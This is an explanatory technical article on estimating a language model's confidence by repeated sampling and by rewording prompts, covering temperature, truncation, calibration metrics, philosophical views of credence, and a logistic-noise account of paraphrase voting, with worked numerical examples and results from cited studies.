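# Repeated sampling and prompt rewording as ways to estimate a language model's credence

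## What are the two ways of estimating how confident a language model is?

Large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, write fluently whether or not their answers are right. A confidence estimate gives an answer a number from 0 to 1, so that users can tell which answers are more reliable. *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple use of this number, in which the system gives the answer if the number reaches a threshold and otherwise replies that it does not know.

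Researchers can ask a language model to state how confident it is, or they can measure how much its answers vary. To measure variation, they can send the same prompt many times and count how often the same answer comes back, or they can ask the question in several wordings and average the results or take a vote. Both methods measure agreement across many answers, and Xia and colleagues group them as "consistency-based methods". But repeated sampling keeps the prompt fixed while rewording changes it, and the two can give very different numbers for the same question.

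Many researchers want the estimate to represent the model's credence, or degree of belief. For example, a person who is 80% confident that something is true has a credence of 0.8 in it (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Bayesian Epistemology*). If exactly one of a set of possibilities must be true, the credences in them should sum to 1. Whether language models have credences at all is an open question. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) think it is plausible that they do, but that the evidence is inconclusive.

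### From next-token probabilities to an answer

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Keeling and Street use the prompt "Who directed Fight Club?" A program draws a token according to these probabilities and may get "David". It adds that token to the prompt and runs the model again, and the next draw may return "Fincher". The probability of the whole answer is the probability of "David" multiplied by the probability of "Fincher" after "David" has been added.

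Decoding is the procedure that picks a model's output tokens. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable next token, so the same prompt gives the same answer every time. *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (2024) mostly relies on greedy decoding because it works with any model that returns text. However, greedy decoding shows only the model's top response, not the probabilities behind it.

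The alternative is to draw tokens at random according to their probabilities. A setting called temperature, *T*, adjusts those probabilities before the draw. The network first produces a raw score, or logit, $x_k$ for each token *k*, and the program converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{x_k/T}}{\sum_i e^{x_i/T}}$$

At temperature *T* = 1, the probabilities are usually those the model learned in training. Suppose two answers have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 at that setting, so the odds are 9 to 1. At *T* = 0.5, the odds rise to 81 to 1 and the leading answer has a probability of about 0.99. At *T* = 2, the odds fall to 3 to 1 and its probability is 0.75. As *T* approaches 0, its probability approaches 1 and sampling becomes greedy decoding.

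### The sampling estimate

The sampling estimate holds the prompt and the temperature fixed, draws *n* answers independently, and takes the share that agree with a given answer *a*:

$$\hat{p}(a) = \frac{\text{number of the } n \text{ answers that match } a}{n}$$

If 95 of 100 answers to the Fight Club question name David Fincher, the estimate for Fincher is 0.95. If 40 name Fincher, 35 name Sofia Coppola and 25 name Quentin Tarantino, the estimate for Fincher is 0.40.

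Repeated sampling began as a way of getting better answers. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) had models write out their reasoning before the final answer, sampled 40 outputs per question and kept the most frequent answer. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, this raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% with greedy decoding to 74.4%. Later researchers used the share of samples that gave the most frequent answer as a confidence score, often still calling it self-consistency. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, for example, Ding (2026) draws 50 answers at temperature 1 and divides the count of the most common one by 50.

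When the model reasons before it answers, only the final answers are compared, so two outputs that reach 18 by different reasoning count as agreeing. The share of outputs that end in 18 therefore estimates the total probability of reaching 18 across every reasoning text the model might have written. Nobody can compute that sum directly, so sampling is the practical way to estimate it. Greedy decoding follows a single reasoning text, which can end in a different answer from most of the others.

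The agreement rate depends partly on the rule for deciding whether free-text answers such as "Fincher" and "David Fincher" are the same. On a four-option question, the most common answer always gets at least a quarter of the votes, so a score of 0.3 is close to the minimum. Ding therefore tests the agreement rate as a score rather than assuming it is a calibrated probability.

### The paraphrase estimate

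The paraphrase estimate asks the model the same question in different wordings. People have long complained that small changes in phrasing greatly change language models' probabilities. *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (2020) gives an example in which replacing "devoted" with "dedicated" in a correct answer raised its probability from 0.04 to 0.94. That example reworded the answer, whereas *Strength in Numbers* (Portillo Wightman, Delucia and Dredze, 2023) varied the prompt and used agreement across prompts as the confidence score. On ten multiple-choice datasets, this score was better calibrated than the log probability of the answer to a single prompt.

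Researchers now compute the paraphrase estimate in three common forms. One is to average the answer's probability over the *m* wordings $w_1, \dots, w_m$:

$$\bar{p}(a) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} p(a \mid w_j)$$

Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026), in *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, use a variant of this method with five wordings per fact, such as "[X] was authored by [Y]" and "The author of [X] is [Y]". They fill in each candidate answer, compute the probability of the complete sentence, and rescale the probabilities so that they sum to 1 across the candidates. They count an answer's probability only under the wordings where it is the most probable candidate, and use zero for the other wordings. Both versions of the method need either the model's probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide, or many samples for each wording.

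A vote among greedy answers requires only the model's text output. The researcher collects one greedy answer for each wording of a question and reports the share that agree. Yang, Chen and Pitas (2024), in *Just rephrase it!*, give an example in which three wordings produce "Athens" twice and "Paris" once, so the confidence in Athens is about 0.67. Their experiments used ten rewordings per question, generally written by a second copy of the model being tested. Greedy decoding adds no randomness, so any disagreement among the answers comes from the change in wording.

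One can also draw a single random answer per wording and take the vote among those answers. Yang and colleagues tested this as well, drawing each token from the 40 most probable. Wording and chance vary together here, so one cannot tell from the vote alone which of them produced a dissenting answer.

Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues (2026) measure the two sources separately in *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs*. They collect one greedy answer to each of five paraphrases, and five answers to one unchanged prompt under a random decoding method. They then compute an entropy, which is 0 when all five answers mean the same thing, whereas the estimates above report a share. Random decoding can reveal variation that greedy decoding hides. For example, when asked who voiced Gomez in the Addams Family cartoons, Google's Gemma 3 27B consistently gives the right answer, John Astin, under greedy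 decoding, but sometimes answers Ted Cassidy with temperature sampling.

### One question in four wordings

A constructed example shows how far the estimates can diverge. A question has two possible answers, A and B, each a single token, and the model replies without reasoning first. At temperature 1, the probability of A is 0.9 under three wordings of the question and 0.1 under a fourth.

| Procedure | Confidence in A |
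|---|---|
| Many samples from wording 1, 2 or 3 | tends to 0.90 |
| Many samples from wording 4 | tends to 0.10 |
| Average of the four probabilities | 0.70 |
| Vote among four greedy answers | 0.75 |
| Vote with one random answer per wording | 0, 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 or 1; on average 0.70 |

Someone who samples a single wording gets 0.9 or 0.1 depending on which one they happened to write, and drawing more samples only makes the answer more precise. (How much of the spread comes from wording and how much from sampling is a variance calculation of its own.)

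The average and the greedy vote are close here, but they can differ more. The vote counts a probability of 0.9 or 0.51 as one vote for A. If the first three probabilities were 0.51, the vote would still give 0.75, but the average would fall to 0.41 and favour B. The average approaches the greedy vote as the temperature *T* approaches 0. In the original example, the average is 0.63 at *T* = 2, 0.74 at *T* = 0.5, and 0.75 in the limit.

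The results also depend on which wordings are included. Adding a fifth that behaves like the fourth would lower the average to 0.58 and the greedy vote to 0.60.

### Is any of these numbers the model's credence?

The received view in philosophy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief*, is that people believe propositions, which are what sentences express. If the four wordings ask the same thing, they concern one proposition, and the model should have one credence in it. Some philosophers hold that people believe sentences instead, because a person can accept a sentence without noticing that another is equivalent to it. On that view, the model could have a different credence for each wording, and 0.9 and 0.1 could both be right.

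On the standard view, a model can't have both a credence of 0.9 in A, taken from wording 1, and a credence of 0.9 in B, taken from wording 4, because these sum to 1.8. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the problem using bets. An agent with credence *c* in a proposition should be willing to pay 100 × *c* dollars for a ticket worth 100 dollars if the proposition is true. An agent with these two credences would pay 90 dollars for a ticket on A and 90 for a ticket on B. Since exactly one of A and B is true, it would collect 100 dollars and be certain to lose 80.

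Averaging across the wordings gives credences that sum to 1, with 0.70 for A and 0.30 for B. The greedy vote does too, with 0.75 and 0.25, and so does using only wording 1. The requirement that credences sum to 1 rules out mixing the wordings carelessly, but it doesn't determine which of these three methods to use.

Keeling and Street doubt that any current method estimates a model's credence. They object to sampling because the user picks the temperature, which affects how often each answer appears, while the model's credence, if it has one, is in its weights. They accept that sampling at the temperature used in training (typically 1), without cutting off improbable tokens, partly answers this objection. But they argue that nobody has explained why a credence should show up as a frequency of answers. Using the probability of "Yes" as the credence has other problems. "Sure" and "absolutely"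 also affirm, and it is unclear how much weight to give "probably". The probabilities also differ between "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?", and any rule that uses only one of these prompts chooses it arbitrarily.

They mention in a footnote that some form of consistency-based estimation might deal with the differences between wordings, but that it would need its own theoretical justification. That seems right. The average of 0.70 doesn't depend on one accidental phrasing, and it keeps information that the greedy vote discards, but it still depends on the temperature and on who wrote the list of wordings. People disagree about whether the fourth wording reveals real uncertainty or is just a bad measurement, and we can't resolve that by calculating an average.

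### Calibration error, Brier score and AUROC

Nobody can look up a model's credence, so researchers score confidence estimates against whether the answers are correct. Three measures are standard.

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into bins of similar confidence, then averages the gap between each bin's average confidence and its share of correct answers, weighting each bin by its number of answers. In a perfectly calibrated system, 80% of the answers with confidence 0.8 are correct. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower ECE and Brier scores are better. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

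Another constructed example has ten answers. Five have confidence 0.9, and four of those are correct. The other five have confidence 0.6, and two of those are correct. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.1 and 0.2, so the ECE is 0.15. The Brier score is 0.225, a little better than the 0.25 that comes from always reporting 0.5. The AUROC is 0.71. Halving every confidence, to 0.45 and 0.30, raises the ECE to 0.225 and the Brier score to about 0.27, but the AUROC stays at 0.71 because the order of the answers has not changed. AUROC measures only ranking, so an estimate can have an excellent AUROC even when every confidence is far too high.

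The opposite case is a constant confidence, such as the baseline Yang and colleagues use, a user who trusts every answer completely. For Mistral-7B on a set of school science questions, 25.8% of the greedy answers were wrong, so this baseline has an ECE of 0.258. Its AUROC is 0.5 because every answer gets the same confidence. They report a Brier score of 0.517 for it, twice what the definition above gives, so their Brier scores are not directly comparable with those of Kissling and colleagues, who use that definition.

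All three measures compare confidence with correctness rather than with a credence, so an estimate can match the model's credence and still score badly. In tests by Taparia and colleagues, Gemma 3 27B consistently answered "The Gangster" when asked for Walter Matthau's first film; the correct answer is "The Kentuckian". If the model has a credence in its answer and that credence is near 1, an estimate near 1 would be accurate but would get almost the worst possible Brier score on this question. An estimate can also score well without matching the model's credence. Keeling and Street quote a remark by Stephanie Lin and colleagues that a model could be calibrated just by imitating a calibrated person, whatever its own state.

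*Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that calibration and ranking don't measure whether confidence stays the same when a question is reworded without changing its meaning. A sampling estimate that uses one wording per question could score well across a thousand questions and still return 0.9 or 0.1 for the same question, depending on the phrasing.

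## What does repeated sampling from a single wording measure?

When the prompt is fixed, answers differ only because the program draws tokens at random. The share of samples that give an answer *a* therefore estimates $p(a \mid x)$, the probability that the model produces *a* given the prompt *x* and the decoding settings.

For a model that reasons first, this is a sum over every reasoning text *r* it might write. Each term is the probability of writing *r* multiplied by the probability of answering *a* after it:

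$$p(a \mid x) = \sum_r p(r \mid x)\, p(a \mid x, r)$$

Suppose a model solves a maths problem by one of two methods, and the method and the answer each take one token. It picks method 1 with probability 0.6, and then answers 18 with probability 0.4 and 20 with probability 0.6. It picks method 2 with probability 0.4, and then answers 18 with probability 0.95 and 20 with probability 0.05. The probability of 18 is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.62. Greedy decoding would produce method 1 and the answer 20, but about 62 of every 100 samples would have the answer 18.

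Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each output by its probability instead of counting every output once. With PaLM-540B on GSM8K, this cut accuracy from 74.4% to 59.9%. The drop makes sense because probable outputs already appear more often in the sample, so weighting counts their probability twice. Short outputs also get large weights, since they have fewer token probabilities to multiply. Adjusting the weights for length made them nearly equal and brought accuracy back to 74.1%.

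The probability that a model gives an answer is different from the probability that the answer is correct. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a model's expected accuracy on a question as the share of correct answers in an unlimited number of samples. In the example, the vote share for 18 tends to 0.62 whichever answer is right, but expected accuracy is 0.62 if the right answer is 18 and 0.38 if it is 20. The paper also distinguishes how often the model answers a question correctly from whether a particular response is correct. Someone who knew that expected accuracy was exactly 0.62 would still get an average Brier score of 0.24 when scored on single responses, because each response is either right or wrong.

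### How many samples does it take?

Each sample either matches the answer or doesn't, so the standard error of the vote share is that of any estimated proportion:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If the true probability is 0.7, the standard error is 0.145 with 10 samples, 0.072 with 40 and 0.046 with 100. Reducing it to 0.01 would take 2,100 samples.

Small samples cause two further problems. If all ten answers agree, the observed share is 1 and the formula gives a standard error of zero, even though an answer with a probability of only 0.74 would fill all ten places in about 5% of such samples. The share of the most common answer is also too high on average, because that answer is chosen using the same sample that measures its share. If two answers each have a probability of 0.5, the larger share in a sample of ten averages 62%.

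In practice, the first few samples bring most of the benefit. In *Calibrating Large Language Models with Sample Consistency*, Lyu, Shridhar and colleagues (2024) varied the number of samples from GPT-3.5-turbo and found that the Brier score usually stopped improving after 15 to 20. They suggest 3 to 5 for a tight budget. This roughly matches the formula. For a fixed answer, Monte Carlo error adds *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* to the expected Brier score, which at *p* = 0.7 is 0.042 with 5 samples and about 0.01 with 20.

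The number of samples can also vary by question. Ding simulated a rule that stops sampling once a consensus has formed. The rule used 19.8 samples per question on average instead of 50, and the majority answer was wrong just as often.

### Reading the probability without sampling

If the model answers without reasoning and the provider exposes token probabilities, there is often no need to sample. The probability of a short answer follows directly from the model's output, and sampling would estimate the same quantity with added Monte Carlo error. (Lyu and colleagues had no access to probabilities from GPT-3.5-turbo or GPT-4, so for those models they had to sample.)

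The difficulty is that one answer can take many forms. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, give the example of "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris". They define a function *B* that assigns every output text *z* to a class of answers with the same meaning. The probability of class *k* is then the sum over all its texts:

$$p(k \mid x) = \sum_{z:\, B(z) = k} p(z \mid x)$$

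One can also estimate this sum by drawing texts, grouping them and counting. For short answers, listing only the most probable texts may be enough. In *Don't Throw Away Your Beams*, Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues (2026) do this with beam search, which keeps the most probable partial texts at each step and returns distinct answers with their exact probabilities. They used it because random sampling wastes effort on short answers by repeating them. When they drew ten answers per trivia question from Gemma 3 4B, 30–50% of the samples repeated an earlier one if the answer was two to four tokens long.

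In one of the paper's illustrations, the question is who sang "Thriller". Two of five random samples name Michael Jackson, which gives a confidence of 0.4. Beam search finds "Michael Jackson" and "M. Jackson" as separate texts, and adding their probabilities gives 0.58.

Beam search also has an error, because it ignores every answer outside its list. Fadeeva and colleagues claim that its squared error is guaranteed to be smaller than that of sampling if the *M* listed answers cover more than $1 - 1/(2\sqrt{M})$ of the probability, or 84.2% when *M* = 10. That threshold is too low. Suppose the list covers 85%, everything on it agrees with the chosen answer and everything else disagrees. Beam search then gives 1.0 instead of 0.85, an error of 0.15, while ten random samples have a standard error of 0.11. Their proof uses an upper bound on the sampling variance where it needs a lower bound. Coverage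 above *M*/(*M* + 1), or 91% for ten answers, is enough to guarantee the smaller error.

The experiments don't depend on this condition. Fadeeva and colleagues tested six models on six question-answering datasets, with ten candidates per question. Their simplest score is the average difference in meaning between the chosen answer and the candidates. Averaged over the datasets, this score was better at picking out bad answers when the candidates came from beam search than when they came from random sampling. This was true for all six models, though the gain was tiny for one. In tests with Gemma 3 4B, the advantage mostly disappeared once answers reached about seven tokens.

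Both methods depend on the rule for grouping answers. A common rule puts two answers in the same group if a second language model judges that each implies the other. The choice of rule can change the result a lot. Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, drew ten answers to each of 790 questions from TruthfulQA, a dataset about common misconceptions. A rule based on shared wording put all ten answers in one group for 40% of the questions, while a rule based on numerical representations of meaning, applied to the same answers, did so for 79%.

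### Temperature and truncation

Changing the temperature changes the quantity that the vote share estimates. For a choice between two single-token answers, temperature *T* divides the log-odds between them by *T*. An answer with a probability of 0.7 at *T* = 1 has a probability of 0.845 at *T* = 0.5 and 0.604 at *T* = 2. With more samples at *T* = 0.5, the vote share converges to 0.845, not 0.7. In this simple case, multiplying the log-odds by *T* undoes the change.

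With reasoning, this correction no longer works, because the program applies the temperature to each token separately. Two other operations sound similar. One could raise the probability of each complete output, reasoning included, to the power 1/*T* and rescale, or do the same to the total probability of each final answer. In the example with two methods, the three give different probabilities for the answer 18:

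| What the temperature acts on | *T* = 1 | *T* = 0.5 | *T* near 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each token (ordinary sampling) | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0 |
| Complete outputs | 0.62 | 0.61 | 1 |
| Final answers | 0.62 | 0.73 | 1 |

Ordinary sampling at a low temperature favours method 1 because it is the more probable first step, whatever answers follow it. But the most probable complete output is method 2 followed by the answer 18, with a probability of 0.38. Lowering the temperature can therefore reduce the vote share of the answer that was most common at *T* = 1.

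*Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) proves that low-temperature sampling does not draw from the sharpened distribution over complete outputs. In a two-token example from *Sharpen Without Search* (2026), outputs that begin with a token whose continuations are uncertain have a total probability of 0.308 under sampling at *T* = 0.5, but 0.213 under the sharpened distribution over complete outputs. Sampling from the latter distribution is hard, and *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) reports that the samplers proposed for it do not sample from it accurately with realistic amounts of computation.

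Truncation removes improbable tokens before one is drawn. Top-k sampling keeps the *k* most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose combined probability exceeds a threshold. If three answers have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, a top-p threshold of 0.8 removes the third and raises the others to 0.78 and 0.22. The third answer will then never appear, however many samples are drawn. When the model reasons before answering, truncation can also remove a first step and everything that would have followed it. In the two-method example, a threshold of 0.5 removes method 2 and then removes 18 from method 1, so 18 never appears even though its total probability without truncation is 62%.

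To avoid both distortions, Keeling and Street recommend a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 1, which means no truncation.

Many experiments use other settings. Wang and colleagues sampled PaLM-540B at a temperature of 0.7 from the top 40 tokens, and Lyu and colleagues used a temperature of 0.4. In *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models*, Xiao, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025) pooled five samples from each of six temperatures between 0.25 and 1.5. A single-token answer with a probability of 0.7 would get a vote share of about 0.76 from that mixture.

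Such choices can be reasonable if the aim is to catch mistakes. Cecere, Bacciu and colleagues (2025), in *Monte Carlo Temperature*, looked for the temperature at which sampling best separated right answers from wrong ones and found that no single temperature was always best. For the model Falcon-40B, the best temperature was 0.6 on trivia questions and 0.3 on a set of maths problems. They then drew five answers per question, each at a different temperature from 0.1 to 1. On average, this came within 3.8% of the score at the best temperature, which is only known afterwards. A fixed temperature chosen for its results on other models and datasets fell short by 5.3%.

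Small samples are one reason why temperature affects these scores. Suppose that at *T* = 1 the leading answer has a probability of 0.99 on one question and 0.999 on another. Ten samples are then unanimous 90% of the time on the first and 99% on the second, so they rarely distinguish the two questions. At *T* = 2, those figures fall to 38% and 73% for single-token answers with one rival. The higher temperature makes the difference easier to see, but the vote share no longer estimates the original probabilities.

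Sometimes the user can't choose the sampling settings. When Ding sampled three of Anthropic's Claude models, Ding could not control the temperature, turn off the models' internal reasoning, or check that the draws were independent. In such cases, the vote share estimates a probability under unknown settings, so comparing it with another model's vote share is risky.

### Do answers that agree tend to be correct?

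Lyu and colleagues tested vote shares on nine reasoning datasets, with 40 samples per question. They also tested two other summaries of the same votes, one based on entropy and the other on the gap between the shares of the top two answers. With GPT-4, the three summaries had Brier scores between 0.114 and 0.119. Asking the model to state its confidence gave 0.154 when it used words and 0.181 when it used percentages.

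For open models, they compared the vote share with a score computed from token probabilities. LLaMA-70B had a Brier score of 0.154 with the vote share and 0.252 with the token score. The token score averages the log probabilities of every token in the output, including the reasoning, so it measures how predictable one piece of text was, not the probability of the final answer. The comparison therefore doesn't show that sampling is better than reading $p(a \mid x)$ directly.

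Xiao and colleagues tested the assumption behind all such scores, which they call the consistency hypothesis. Its most practical form is that a correct answer resembles the model's other answers to the same question more than an incorrect one does. On average, this held in all eight datasets they tested, which covered question answering, summarisation and writing database queries. Incorrect answers also resembled one another less than correct answers did. Using an answer's average similarity to the other samples as its confidence gave an AUROC of 0.82 on a dataset of questions about a passage, 0.80 on trivia and 0.74 on database queries. Using the average log probability of its tokens instead gave 0.75, 0.74 and 0.62.

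The hypothesis depends on wrong answers varying between samples. If a model makes the same mistake every time, the vote share will be high even though the answer is wrong. Xiao and colleagues found a weaker relationship on database queries when the model had been fine-tuned for that task, and they suggest that fine-tuning may make its wrong outputs less varied.

Ding's July 2026 audit found many repeated mistakes in answers from OpenAI's 2025 GPT-4.1 family of models. Fifty-three participants in a graduate computer science course collected the answers, using questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, and AIME, a maths competition. Agreement among answers to the same question weakly predicted whether the majority answer was correct, with rank correlations of 0.20 to 0.59 (1 would be a perfect match in order).

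The largest model, GPT-4.1, gave the most consistent answers but was no more accurate. On GPQA, at least 80% of its samples gave the same answer in 77% of cases, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. For the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, the figures were 62% and 36%. Similarly, in a smaller test on Claude models, Opus 4.7 was more consistent than Sonnet 4.6 but slightly less accurate (58% against 63%).

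Monte Carlo error can't explain this. With 50 samples per question, a vote share of 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.06, so most of these answers had a high probability under the prompt. More samples would only have confirmed that, although a different wording might have changed some of the answers.

### How post-training narrows the distribution

How closely a model's vote shares match its accuracy depends heavily on its training. Nakkiran and colleagues sampled at temperature 1 from models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters and grouped the answers by meaning. Vote shares were well calibrated for base models, which have had only pretraining, when the answer was a single word or a sentence, but they were not reliably calibrated for models with post-training.

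Their explanation starts from the pretraining objective, which rewards a model for giving high probability to the text that comes next. Suppose a model puts 70% of its probability on its leading answer across many questions, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. Shifting some probability away from the leading answers would improve its predictions, so pretraining should remove the error if the adjustment is easy to learn. The adjustment requires the network to have information about its own likely answer before it writes the first token. This argument does not apply to post-training, which has other objectives.

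The same theory predicts that reasoning will worsen calibration, since the likely answer may be unclear until the reasoning is done. Nakkiran and colleagues found that it did, even in base models, but Lyu and colleagues found that written reasoning improved the Brier score for nearly every model. These findings are compatible because a Brier score also improves when confidence separates right answers from wrong ones more sharply, even if calibration doesn't improve. Reasoning can also improve calibration in a model that was badly calibrated without it. In Ding's audit, it cut GPT-4.1 mini's calibration error on GPQA from 0.30 to 0.22.

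Other researchers have measured the narrowing without sampling, so Monte Carlo error can't be the cause. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) examined the exact probabilities that models give to each number when asked to pick one. In every pair of models, the instruction-tuned version had lower entropy than its base version, before any truncation. On 22,267 factual queries, *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) found that post-training raised the calibration error of Mistral-Nemo-12B from 0.017 to 0.264. The base models it tested made high-confidence errors on at most 0.5% of queries, while the post-trained models often gave invented answers a probability of 0.95 or more.

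The sampling estimate is least useful when all the samples agree, because every answer then gets a confidence of 1. Liu compared the base and post-trained versions of Qwen3-14B on 200 TruthfulQA questions, with ten samples each at temperature 1. All ten answers fell into one group for 1.0% of the questions with the base model and 28.5% with the post-trained one. On such questions, the sampling estimate has an AUROC of exactly 0.5. The entropy of the individual tokens was still slightly informative, with an AUROC of 0.603.

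On the full set of 790 questions, raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1 cut the share with complete agreement from 62% to 40%, but raising it further to 1.5 only cut the share to 38%. The share also varied widely between models. In Liu's smaller tests, it was 5.5% for LLaMA-3.2-3B and 0.5% for Tulu-3, a post-trained model built on Llama 3.1 8B, which suggests that the training recipe matters. Liu traces the narrowing in one family of models to a stage that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) says it is generally unclear which stage is responsible, partly because developers rarely release the intermediate versions.

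The narrowing also depends on the prompt. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) measured five post-trained models on their own conversations and found that entropy was much lower in the assistant's turns than in the user's. A vote share from a chat prompt may therefore be a poor estimate of the same model's probabilities in another format.

Developers could also train a model to adjust its vote share directly. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) proposes a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to each question. It rewards correct answers for agreeing with the other samples and incorrect ones for disagreeing. If the method works as intended, mistakes become scattered again, and a low vote share becomes a better sign that an answer is wrong.

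## What does asking the same question in different words measure?

Greedy decoding adds no randomness, so the share of wordings that produce a given answer measures how sensitive the model's answer is to wording.

Portillo Wightman and colleagues tested their prompt-agreement score on three older models (T0, FLAN-T5 and GPT-3). The score combines the agreement between answers to different prompts with the answers' log probabilities. People wrote some of the prompts, and a language model generated more. A vote among four prompts can take only a few values, so adding prompts makes the score finer. Log probabilities also help to separate ties, since the vote doesn't reflect how probable each answer was.

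A vote also needs a rule for when few answers agree. Kissling and colleagues describe schemes that give no answer unless, say, two of five wordings produce the same one. Unanswered questions then count as having no calibration error, so a system could look better calibrated just by answering fewer questions. Their experiments use a rule that always gives an answer.

None of this explains why the share of agreeing wordings should resemble a probability. Yang and colleagues offer a proof that it can.

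### Rewording as noise on the logit margin

Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B. The logit margin *m* is the log-odds between them, so the model's probability for A is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}$$

Greedy decoding picks A whenever *m* is above zero. In the proof, each rewording adds a random amount ε to the margin. If *F* is the cumulative distribution of ε and is symmetric around zero, the share of rewordings with the greedy answer A is

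$$P(m+\varepsilon>0) = 1-F(-m) = F(m)$$

If ε follows a logistic distribution with mean 0 and scale 1, its cumulative distribution function is $F(m) = 1/(1+e^{-m})$, which is the formula for *p*. A user who sees only text could then recover the hidden probability by counting greedy answers.

For example, if *p* is 0.7, the margin is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. A rewording changes the answer to B if it lowers the margin by more than 0.85, and this noise does so 30% of the time.

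Noise of scale 1 is large, with a standard deviation of about 1.8 in log-odds. A rewording one standard deviation below the mean would take A from 0.7 to 0.28, and one above would take it to 0.93. Also, the *m* in the proof is the margin at the average of the model's internal representations of the rewordings, which can differ from the margin for the original question.

### Random sampling adds the same kind of noise

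A program can draw a token with the right probabilities by adding a separate random number from the standard Gumbel distribution to each logit and picking the token with the largest total. This is called the Gumbel-max trick.

To see why it works, write each Gumbel number as −ln *E*, where *E* is a random waiting time for an event that happens once per unit of time on average. The noisy logit for token *k* is then

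$$x_k - \ln E_k = -\ln\left(\frac{E_k}{e^{x_k}}\right)$$

The fraction on the right is a waiting time for an event with rate $e^{x_k}$. The token with the largest noisy logit is the one whose event happens first. Event *k* happens first with probability equal to its rate divided by the sum of all the rates, which is the model's probability for token *k* at temperature 1.

With two answers, only the difference between the two Gumbel numbers affects which answer is chosen, and that difference follows a logistic distribution with mean 0 and scale 1. Sampling at temperature 1 is therefore the same as adding the noise that Yang and colleagues assume for rewordings and then decoding greedily. At temperature *T*, the noise has scale *T*.

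It follows that rewording noise of scale *s* acts like a temperature of *s*:

$$\text{share of greedy answers for A} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m/s}}$$

A probability of 0.7 therefore becomes 0.845 at *s* = 0.5 and 0.604 at *s* = 2, as it does under repeated sampling at those temperatures.

The equivalence holds only for the shares of answers over many draws. A sampler adds new noise to every answer, while a given wording shifts the margin by the same amount each time it is used.

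*Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) shows that the sampler's noise comes from outside the model. Ali had Qwen2.5-7B answer multiple-choice questions many times, using one random seed for all the questions on each pass. This didn't change the answer probabilities for any question, but a random number that favoured the letter B on one question also favoured it on others. The model therefore tended to get questions with the same correct letter right or wrong together. When Ali gave each answer its own seed, tests on several models and datasets detected no such pattern.

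### Combining the two sources

Someone who draws random answers to reworded questions adds both kinds of noise. Yang and colleagues treat the sum as approximately logistic, with scale

$$s = \sqrt{s_{\text{sampling}}^2 + s_{\text{rewording}}^2}$$

This step is reasonable. They then replace the curve with a straight line:

$$\text{share for A} \approx 0.5 + \frac{p-0.5}{s}$$

The line is accurate when *p* is near 0.5, but it can give values below 0 or above 1. With *p* = 0.9 and *s* = 0.5, it gives 1.3.

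| Model's probability *p* | Noise scale *s* | Share from the logistic formula | Share from the linear approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.845 | 0.90 |
| 0.7 | 2 | 0.604 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.988 | 1.30 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 0.750 | 0.70 |

The linear formula still has the right direction: more noise moves the share towards 0.5.

Combined noise also explains why two forms of the paraphrase estimate differ. With one random answer per wording, the expected share for A is A's probability averaged over the wordings. When both noise sources have scale 1 and *p* is 0.7, this average is 0.638, while the greedy vote tends to 0.7. So even if the assumptions held exactly, only the greedy vote would recover the model's probability.

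### How rewording performed

Yang and colleagues tested Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B on multiple-choice science questions from ARC-Challenge, ARC-Easy and OpenBookQA. They compared four ways of rewriting a question. "Reword" swaps in synonyms, "rephrase" changes the structure, "paraphrase" rebuilds the sentence, and "expansion" adds detail or context. They used ten rewritten versions for each estimate and counted the first letter from A to D in the model's text as its answer.

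The results for Mistral-7B on ARC-Challenge include the most striking comparison. The Brier scores here run from 0 to 2.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One greedy answer, confidence always 1 | 0.742 | 0.258 | 0.517 | 0.500 |
| Token probabilities, original wording | 0.742 | 0.252 | 0.503 | 0.741 |
| Greedy vote, "expansion" | 0.602 | 0.133 | 0.509 | 0.847 |
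| Top-k sampling, original wording | 0.746 | 0.272 | 0.511 | 0.600 |
| Top-k sampling, "rephrase" | 0.640 | 0.106 | 0.485 | 0.820 |
| Top-k sampling, "reword" | 0.547 | 0.050 | 0.543 | 0.864 |

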